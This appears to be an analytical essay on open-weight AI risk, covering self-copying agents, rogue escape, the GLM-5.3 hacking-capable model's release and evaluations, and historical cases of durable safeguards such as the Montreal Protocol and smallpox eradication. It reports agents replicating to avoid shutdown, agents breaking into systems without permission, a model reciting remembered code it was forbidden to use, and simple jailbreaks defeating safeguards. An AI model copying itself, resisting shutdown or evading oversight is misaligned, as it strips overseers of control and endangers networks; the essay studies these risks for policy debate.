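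Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had launched the agents, told them to spread and left the target machines without passwords. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). The missing passwords make the test a poor guide to how quickly an agent could spread through real networks. The instruction to spread matters less for agents built to do harm, since a hostile builder would give the same one. At Fudan University in Shanghai, 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026).

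**Avoiding shutdown.** METR thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. A simple model of growth shows what defenders would have to achieve. If each copy produces new ones at a rate *g* and defenders remove copies at a rate *d*, then *N*₀ copies become, after *t* days,

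*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · e^((*g* − *d*)*t*).

Zhou and Freeman expect a household-device worm to double every few days. If it doubles every three days and nobody removes copies, *g* is about 0.23 per day, and one infected device becomes two million in about nine weeks. To stop the growth, defenders would have to clean about a fifth of the infected devices every day. That is difficult when owners don't know their television boxes are infected and the manufacturers no longer send updates. Defenders could also lower *g* by fixing the weakness that lets the worm in.

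METR gave lower priority to a separate test for rogue replication than to tests of general autonomy and adaptability. An agent that can't recover from unexpected problems is unlikely to survive for long, even if it can copy itself.

### Stronger defenders and a single success

A self-sustaining hostile agent would have serious disadvantages. It would run on a model some months behind the best, use stolen or rented computing power, and have to spend much of its effort hiding. Defenders have better models, far more chips and the law on their side. If the agent attacks a company that uses all of these well, it will probably lose.

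The opposing argument is that defenders have to stop every attempt. Even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, an agent that runs for years can make a great many. However, copies of the same agent will tend to fail in the same way.

Which view is right depends on the harm. Attackers already succeed against some companies every day, and society survives because it can repair the damage. A single success would be enough only if nobody could contain the harm, as with an engineered pandemic. An agent would need people or automated laboratories to make the pathogen, which gives defenders chances to stop it without touching the agent's software. A terrorist with laboratory skills and an obedient model seems a more immediate danger than an agent acting alone.

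Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* recommends putting political effort into prevention only where waiting for the first warning would be too late. Takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Hacking by criminals with open-weight models does not, because people would see the damage grow. This reasoning is sound for obedient agents that steal money, but less reassuring for a spreading worm, which people might notice early and still be unable to remove.

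### Predictions about the first major attack

In October 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. A pre-mortem is an analysis, written before a disaster, of how it might happen. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions. It counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds.

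Casper discussed two of the predictions in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Pazzanese (2026). He expects the attack to be biological, chemical or digital, the areas that companies and governments already test for. He also expects it to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This second prediction would be hard to get wrong, because it rules out little except an attack using a well-protected closed model. But it does name both open-weight and closed models as possible sources of an attack, and there is recent support for that. On November 18 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked.

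### What people have seen so far

Terrorists and criminals already use obedient AI tools. Antonia Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, now uses AI in combat and daily operations. Former members told Juelich that they had begun using it years earlier. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses.

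Criminal hackers used to buy malicious chatbots from one another and can now make their own from GLM-5.2. But much of the AI-written malware researchers have found is poor, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). One researcher said in June that hackers' skill at using AI hadn't caught up with their desire to use it.

Agents have also acted without permission outside the laboratory. Pazzanese reports that in 2026, agents from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into hundreds of business and government computer systems. Nobody had built these agents to be hostile, and their developers could switch them off. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment from full escape, in which an AI keeps running beyond its developer's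 control. The first two have happened, but in October Sourbut still considered full escape hypothetical. An earlier news report on Palisade's study quoted the same assessment of self-copying agents in its headline, *‘No one has done this in the wild’*. Security experts added that the tests used simplified targets and that defenders could detect the network traffic from the copying.

The lack of known harmful agents built from open-weight models is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for closed models. No provider has records of what a privately run agent did, so investigators have to start from the damage it caused. If it hasn't caused any yet, there is very little for them to find.

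## What followed the release of GLM-5.3

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders because it thought attackers could do too much damage with it. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that built cyberattacks nearly as well. Its release is the clearest test so far of several people's predictions about what would happen if attackers got such a model, but it tests them only on hacking, where defenders can at least install patches.

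### What people expected

Anthropic warned in April that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Two days later, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software, and predicted chaos. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Lambert, who writes about open models, later cited these remarks as examples of forecasts he disputed, though he found Mowshowitz's more reasonable than the other two.

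In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected attackers to exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months, raising the risk of large outages and data breaches in critical infrastructure. Saxe thought that privately run models at least as capable as GLM-5.2 could transform the criminal economy, with one attacker managing a team of hacking agents. A Lawfare columnist thought it was hopeless to try to keep such models from bad actors, and wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has the equivalent of Mythos 5 on their desk.

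A warning that the consequences "could be severe" is compatible with almost any outcome. Chmura's forecast is easier to check, because security agencies and companies keep lists of the flaws that attackers exploit.

### A two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons.

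Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. The ability to exploit them seems to have grown further than Z.ai intended. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the company's scores on two benchmarks:

| Model | CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | ExploitBench (building attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
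| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 24.4% |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks. In a timed test that Baptista and Chen reported, it completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six. Mythos 5 completed 181 in two hours and 247 in six, so it gained much more from the extra four hours.

The delay probably did little to limit misuse. Z.ai described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave out the first two. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or altered the model once the weights were public. It also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still withholding those of the main model.

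Two weeks is also very little time for defenders, since most organisations take far longer to patch even flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Besides publishing a warning, Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for maintainers of free software and gave selected security partners early access.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on August 17 that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

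### What the evaluators found

CAISI, the US government's AI evaluator, published its assessment on September 17. It found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI estimated a somewhat longer lag.

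Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the web-hosting company Donweb, GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A difference of six successes could easily be chance, so the result supports the claim that GLM-5.3 is nearly as good but doesn't establish which model is better. The comparison also uses the April version of Mythos. Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June, is considerably stronger.

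In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues report that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Versions of GLM-5.3 without restrictions were already circulating online by the end of September, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3...* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Decoder. According to the same summary, Anthropic built a reliable attack on Chrome with the Flash version, at a cost of $20.40. Epoch AI's attacks on Chrome with GLM-5.3 had failed, so this one success doesn't show that Chrome is an easy target in general.

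Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so Anthropic's findings need outside support. Its capability findings have that support from CAISI's separate tests and from similar scores that Z.ai had published, though Z.ai benefits from high scores. The bypass rates are Anthropic's own, but the model had never refused a request in Epoch AI's Firefox tests, and it refused none in tests by the security firm Irregular.

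Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment on October 30, which also shows how easily a test can go wrong. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes the test, which used ExploitBench. This benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model writes an attack and submits it to a grading tool, which runs it and records how far it gets. The score for each flaw ranges from 0 to 16, where 16 means the attacker can run any code. Each model generally got one attempt per flaw, with up to 300 exchanges.

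At first GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute looked at the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool, so any attacks it had written counted for nothing. The institute then changed three settings that affected whether the model was in reasoning mode and could see its own earlier reasoning. It ran both GLM models again and compared them with an earlier result for Claude Opus 4.8:

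| Model | Average score (of 16) | Flaws on which it reached the top level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

GLM-5.3 could run arbitrary code on seven of the eight. Kimi K3 had not managed this on any of the 41 flaws in the American and British tests in July, which some people took as a sign that the alarm about open models was exaggerated. That result was reassuring only until the next strong open model came out. On October 2, when GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about a month, the institute had reported, after testing GLM-5.2, that the spread of advanced attack skills to open-weight models was limited.

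The corrected score is close to Z.ai's figure of about 8.70 and CAISI's of about 9.8. CAISI's figure is higher partly because it counted the best of three attempts. The whole run cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw.

The institute also described the limits of its test. It ran V8 by itself, without the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a top score does not mean the model produced a working attack on a browser. The flaws were already public, and the model may have seen fixes or even finished attacks during training.

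Irregular studied that second problem by planting flaws in open-source code and asking GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had drawn on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original can notice what has changed, but this helps much less with an unknown flaw that has been in the code for years, because the remembered version contains the flaw too. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when Irregular had forbidden it. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on memory.

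Irregular also ran 13 simulated attacks with many steps that depend on one another, such as getting into one service, building a route to others and extracting data. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. A criminal with GLM-5.3 therefore has a tool that sometimes carries out a whole attack and more often fails partway.

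### "More or less fine"

On October 6, Lambert argued that the alarm had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought such a leak would have been bad for society and caused more security incidents, but described it as an acceleration of existing trends. He also said that people who feared open models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction and were on course to be wrong.

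Donweb's article likewise found no serious attack that anyone had publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by that date.

Lambert's argument has a gap, because a quiet September can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for almost five months, and Mozilla, for example, had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox. An April release would have given attackers the model before defenders fixed any of those flaws. The quiet month is equally good evidence that withholding the model and using the delay worked.

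The explanation that patching kept September quiet also has a problem. Glasswing's partners repaired much of their own software, but volunteers had fixed only a small fraction of the flaws that Anthropic found in open-source projects. If the explanation were right, attackers should have done much better against the unrepaired open-source software. Nobody has yet published a comparison of attacks on the two groups of software.

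### The disclosures of October

Two weeks after Lambert's article, security teams faced a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, including one called PHP2Shell and one concerning GitLab, a software development platform. People began to call it "Black October". At the end of the month, news broke of a huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

On October 30, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier view but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability without exaggerating it. But he still thought people would muddle through, and observed that the chaos had so far affected only companies running large digital products.

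He also argued that finding a flaw is only one step towards harm. To use the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, a criminal would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it. But criminals have been luring people to malicious websites for decades, so this is probably not the hardest step.

Lambert revised the tone of the prediction more than its substance. Lambert still expected disruption that society could absorb, but now thought it would be rougher than "fine" suggests. Not revising the prediction further was reasonable, because disclosures are poor evidence of harm.

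A vulnerability usually becomes public because a defender found it, reported it to the people responsible and waited for a fix. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai said in August its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. Anthropic had tens of thousands of candidate findings. Any large effort to find flaws will produce a surge of disclosures, whether or not attackers are more active.

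The timing also makes it hard to blame GLM-5.3 for the surge. A report made public in late October after the usual 90 days would have reached the maintainer in late July, before Z.ai had announced the model. Some disclosures happen much faster, so GLM-5.3 may have contributed to the surge, but much of it could have happened even if Z.ai had never published the weights.

Disclosing a flaw still puts people at risk, because anyone can read the disclosure and GLM-5.3 is good at turning a published fix into an attack. If defenders are disclosing flaws faster than hospitals and small companies can install the fixes, more defensive work could temporarily lead to more successful attacks.

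### What the Binance theft shows

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). This is the largest known incident since GLM-5.3's release, and it involved AI, so people on either side of the debate might be tempted to cite it as evidence.

The details of the Binance hack don't support either of them much. The attackers spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, withholding GLM-5.3 would have made no difference. Lambert adds that cryptocurrency companies have been robbed so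 often that another theft is weak evidence of new dangers from AI.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Investigators can often work out how an attacker got in, and sometimes who it was, but they can rarely tell which model wrote the code. When an attacker runs GLM-5.3 privately, no AI company has records that would show which one did.

The absence of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 is only weak evidence that criminals aren't doing serious damage with it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they are. If they were, there might be a 10% chance that somebody would have traced an attack to the model and said so publicly by now. Hearing of no such case should then lower the 50% to about 47%. If the chance of a public attribution were 80%, it should lower the 50% to about 17%. Nobody knows the real chance, but it is probably much closer to 10% than to 80%.

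Attacks also happened before the release. In the week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Anyone measuring the effect of GLM-5.3 has to subtract the attacks that people would have carried out with older models, closed models or no AI.

The short time since the release is a further problem. Suppose that a published model causes disasters at an average rate *r* per year, and that people would recognise one if it happened. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is

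e^(−*rt*).

The weights had been public for about 14 weeks by early December, so *t* is 0.27:

| True rate of disasters | Chance of none in the first 14 weeks |
|---|---|
| One every ten years | 97% |
| One a year | 76% |
| One a month | 4% |

If GLM-5.3 has caused no disasters so far, that would be good evidence against a disaster every month, a rate few people predicted. It would be very weak evidence against one a year, which would be intolerable for a model that nobody can withdraw.

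The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. It could rise as criminals learn to use the model and combine it with better tools, or fall as defenders fix the software it can attack. We can learn almost nothing from the record on hacking about biological harms, which are rarer, larger and harder to repair.

### What would count as evidence

The number of flaws that attackers exploit would be a better measure than the number disclosed. Chmura's forecast would gain support if that number had grown faster since September than before, especially for flaws exploited before a fix existed. Growth concentrated in software that defenders hadn't repaired would support it further. But this would still show only that AI had helped attackers in general, because closed models also improved over the same months.

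Evidence left on hijacked computers could connect attacks to a particular model. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports that attackers have installed open-weight models on hijacked cloud computers. If police or security companies repeatedly found copies of GLM-5.3 on such machines, along with logs of successful attacks, the case for withholding models like it would be much stronger. Evidence that people with little skill were using it for attacks that previously required experts would also make the case much stronger, since skilled state hackers could do a great deal without it.

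Lambert's view would gain support if exploitation and losses stayed close to their earlier trends for a year or two while criminals used GLM-5.3 widely. If few criminals had learned to run the model, a quiet period would be weak evidence that the next one would be quiet too. His case would also be stronger if defenders could show that they had used GLM-5.3 to find and repair important flaws that they couldn't have handled with the closed models available to them. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can benefit defenders, but nobody has measured by how much.

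Both sides can explain away a lot unless they commit to numbers in advance. Someone who fears a single catastrophe can wait indefinitely for it, and someone who expects "an acceleration" can count extensive damage as part of it. Lambert suggests a dividing line between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. To turn that into a forecast, he and his critics would have to agree on how many hospitals or power companies must go down, for how long and by what date.

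## What made protective measures last in other fields

Anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusal training for a few dollars, and defenders have to search their software again each time a stronger model appears. In other fields, people have made protective measures last much longer. Doctors have found no case of smallpox since 1978, and no country has sold leaded petrol for ordinary cars since 2021. Both protections need little effort to maintain because undoing them would cost more than keeping them, which economists call lock-in.

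### How a choice becomes hard to reverse

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars all arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers use both sides at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone has good reason to join it. After that, no driver gains by switching alone, even if the other side would have been better for everyone.

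Many technologies also become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, illustrates this with two technologies whose payoffs grow at different rates:

| People who have already adopted it | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
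| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first person chooses A, because A gives 10 and B gives 4. The second would get slightly more from A than the first did, and still only 4 from B. After 100 people have chosen A, a newcomer would get 20 from A and 4 from B. If those 100 people had all chosen B, the newcomer would have got 34 from B.

Suppose a government prefers B and pays newcomers just enough to choose it. If it starts at once, it pays the first person 6, the second 5.7, and so on until 20 people have B and B's payoff matches A's. The total cost is 63. If the government waits until 100 people have A, it has to subsidise 54 newcomers before B can compete, at a total cost of about 435, almost seven times as much.

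Chance matters more when people have different tastes, as in the version in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. Suppose half of all newcomers get 5.5 more from A than from B, the other half get 5.5 more from B, and each existing user of a technology adds 1 to its payoff. At first, everyone picks their favourite. Once A is six users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and its lead can only grow. If newcomers arrive in random order, each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning. A lead of two raises A's chance to 67%, and a lead of four to 83%.

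Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that markets often get stuck with a worse technology when people know about a better one, because the owner of the better technology can profit by paying early users to adopt it. They also reject the popular example of VHS video recorders beating Betamax, because VHS tapes recorded for longer, which buyers wanted. Their criticism is mainly about whether people lock in the wrong choice, and a protective measure can last without being the best one. But it also implies that a protection is fragile if people would gain a lot by removing it, because someone then has a reason to organise and pay for the change.

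*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applies Arthur's theory of increasing returns to laws and institutions. Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing the same as others, and expectations about which option will win. Policies often have all four. A company that has rebuilt its factory and retrained its staff to comply with a law would have to pay again to undo the changes, and it might lose customers whose equipment depends on the new product.

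Pierson argues that reversing course is often harder in politics than in markets. A badly performing institution rarely has a competitor that can take its customers. Voters can't easily tell which policy caused which result, and the rules for changing laws tend to favour whatever is already in place. Established institutions can still decline, though. Pierson cites a study of 40 American voluntary associations, founded before 1900, that had each enrolled a substantial share of the population at some point. Only ten were still above the study's membership threshold a century or more after their founding.

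Increasing returns entrench harmful products just as well as safer ones. Leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals both had decades of investment behind them, so governments had to overcome that lock-in before they could benefit from lock-in to the replacements.

### Replacing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were widely used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam because they are cheap, stable and non-toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break up and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. By 1987 more than $128 billion of installed equipment in the United States relied on CFCs, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Industries argued they had no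 affordable alternative.

DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, announced in October 1986 that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Governments provided them in September 1987 with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required members to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1998. They later tightened the schedule, so that rich countries had to stop almost completely by the end of 1995 and poorer ones by 2010. Members could agree on stricter limits for chemicals already in the treaty, and the new limits bound all members six months later without being ratified again.

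Companies that had converted their factories to substitutes had little reason to go back, and good reason to want their competitors to follow the same rules. The treaty also put pressure on countries to join. UNEP's *Article 4*, the part of the treaty on trade with non-members, required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in January 1990. From 1993, a member's CFC exports to non-members counted towards its own limit, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. Brack notes an exception for non-members that proved they were following the same limits. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer trading partners and therefore more reason to join.

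Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and worried about the cost of solving it. The treaty gave countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person an extra ten years to comply. Rich members set up the Multilateral Fund to help them pay and promised to share substitute technologies on fair terms, according to *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change*. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty.

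This arrangement didn't stop all cheating. Countries reported almost no production of CFC-11, a CFC often used to make foam, after 2010. But *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), from the US government agency NOAA, reported that emissions had risen. NOAA had been measuring the gas at 12 remote sites. From 2013 its concentration fell only about half as fast as before, and the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%. Polluted air reaching Hawaii from eastern Asia also began to contain extra CFC-11.

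Old foam in buildings leaks CFC-11 for decades, so NOAA checked whether these leaks could explain the increase. For them to do so, the yearly leak rate would have had to double in ten years, from 3.5% to 7%, which NOAA considered very unlikely. The more plausible explanation was that someone had started making the chemical again.

Researchers then used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with weather models, to trace the pollution back to its source. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The Chinese government cracked down on production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious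 Rise*, and emissions fell:

| Years | World emissions of CFC-11 (tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2017 | about 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

The figures come from NOAA (2021) and have wide margins of error, about 10,000 tonnes either way for the world totals. But emissions of related chemicals support them. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce another CFC alongside it, and emissions of both these chemicals from eastern China rose and fell in a similar pattern. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) tentatively attribute the decline to the reporting of the problem and action by Chinese industry and government.

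The episode also revealed weaknesses in the treaty. About five years passed between the first rise in emissions and NOAA's report. Researchers never found the source of part of the increase, because large areas have no suitable monitoring stations. The treaty's members are now expanding the monitoring network, according to the University of Bristol. NOAA estimates that the illegal production left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in products, mostly foam, which will leak the gas slowly for years.

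### Cars that needed unleaded fuel

In 1923 American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking, which happens when fuel burns at the wrong moment. The additive was cheap and worked well, and carmakers designed engines around the improved fuel. Doctors warned from the beginning that lead was poisonous, but leaded petrol stayed on sale almost everywhere for half a century.

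The change began with the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which was aimed mainly at smog and ordered carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by about 90%. From the 1975 models onwards, most carmakers used catalytic converters, which pass the exhaust over a thin layer of platinum or a similar metal that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead coats the metal and stops the reaction, so a few tankfuls of leaded petrol can ruin a converter.

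The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from July 1974. New cars had a narrow filler opening that the wider nozzles for leaded fuel didn't fit. As new cars replaced old ones, demand shifted from leaded to unleaded petrol. If owners replace 8% of cars a year, more than half the cars on the road need unleaded within nine years. Refineries invested in other ways to prevent knocking, and stations had less reason to keep a leaded pump.

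Evidence of lead's harm to health also grew stronger. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, roughly in step with the use of leaded petrol. In the mid-1980s the EPA cut the lead limit for leaded petrol by about 90%, and let refineries trade allowances so that those able to change cheaply could go first. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

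The converters alone would not have been enough. Leaded petrol ruined them but was a few cents cheaper, and surveys in the early 1980s found that more than one in ten cars designed for unleaded had run on it. Some drivers used a funnel or widened the filler opening. A car with a ruined converter usually still runs, so the owner loses little while everyone else breathes the pollution. Protections fitted to a product that its owner controls often have this weakness. The change became lasting when leaded petrol disappeared from filling stations, because drivers could no longer buy it.

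A government could allow leaded petrol again, but it would have to persuade refineries to make a product that damages most modern cars. The remaining exception is aviation, where many small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel because their engines need its resistance to knocking and the industry has been slow to replace it.

### Removing smallpox itself

Most vaccination campaigns have to continue forever. If parents stop vaccinating their children against measles, the disease comes back. Smallpox vaccination could end because people eradicated the virus.

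An outbreak dies out when each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. If someone with smallpox would infect *R* people in a population without immunity, and a fraction *v* of the population is immune, the average falls to roughly

*R* · (1 − *v*).

With *R* at 5 and 85% of people immune, 100 cases lead to 75 new ones, those lead to about 56, and eventually nobody has the disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, when more than ten million people a year were still catching smallpox. Its teams searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, which had the same effect locally without having to reach 85% of people everywhere.

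Several features of smallpox made eradication possible. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, so the teams could find cases without laboratory tests. A single vaccination gave years of protection. Most importantly, the virus infected only humans and did not remain hidden in people who had recovered, so it had nowhere to survive once people stopped spreading it. Campaigners had earlier hoped to eradicate yellow fever, but that virus also lives in monkeys, and mosquitoes can carry it from them back to humans.

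The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The following year a medical photographer died after catching the virus at the University of Birmingham, where a laboratory was studying it. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, declared smallpox eradicated. Governments could then stop vaccinating, which saved far more money than the campaign had cost.

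The smallpox virus still exists in two official collections, one in the United States and one in Russia. Other samples may survive by accident. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storage room at a US government research campus near Washington. People could also rebuild the virus, because scientists have published its genetic sequence. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they made the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

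The end of routine vaccination has also made a return of the disease more dangerous, because most people alive today were born after vaccination stopped and have no immunity. Governments keep vaccine stockpiles for this reason, but they would have to distribute the doses faster than the disease spread.

### Keeping bomb material scarce

The basic physics of a nuclear bomb has been public for decades, but building one also requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in usable amounts. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can easily sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel that is 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. Raising the proportion requires a specialised industrial plant.

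Inspectors can therefore concentrate on the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough to make a bomb. Its inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, put seals on containers and analyse dust for particles that show how highly a plant has enriched its uranium. These checks matter more than radiation detectors at borders, because highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation and a smuggler can shield it.

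When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia inherited a huge stock of this material and had little money to guard it. In 1993 it agreed to turn 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel and sell the fuel to the United States. The process was simple. If technicians mix one kilogram of 90% uranium with about 30 kilograms of 1.5% uranium, the result contains

(0.90 × 1 + 0.015 × 30) / 31 ≈ 4.4%

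uranium-235, which is suitable for a power station but useless for a bomb. By the end of 2013 Russia had diluted all 500 tonnes, enough for about 20,000 warheads. For much of that time, the fuel provided around a tenth of American electricity. Russia earned money from its surplus, and American power companies got fuel they needed anyway.

A country can undo the mixing only if it has an enrichment plant. Most of the work of enrichment goes into the early stages, so getting from 4.4% back to 90% takes only about a quarter to a third of the work of starting with natural uranium. The protection becomes more permanent when a reactor uses the fuel, because the chain reaction destroys most of the uranium-235. The used fuel contains some plutonium, but extracting it requires another specialised plant because the fuel is so radioactive.

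Controls on material have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it, and nine states have the weapons eight decades after the first test. The world still has roughly 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, most of it in Russia and the United States. Modern centrifuge plants are smaller and easier to hide than the enrichment plants of the 1940s, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

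### Four questions about any protection

These cases suggest four questions to ask about a protective measure:

1. What does it cost to undo?
2. How many people, companies or states would have to defect, meaning stop going along with the protection, before serious harm followed?
3. Would anyone notice?
4. Does whoever holds the protected thing want to keep the protection?

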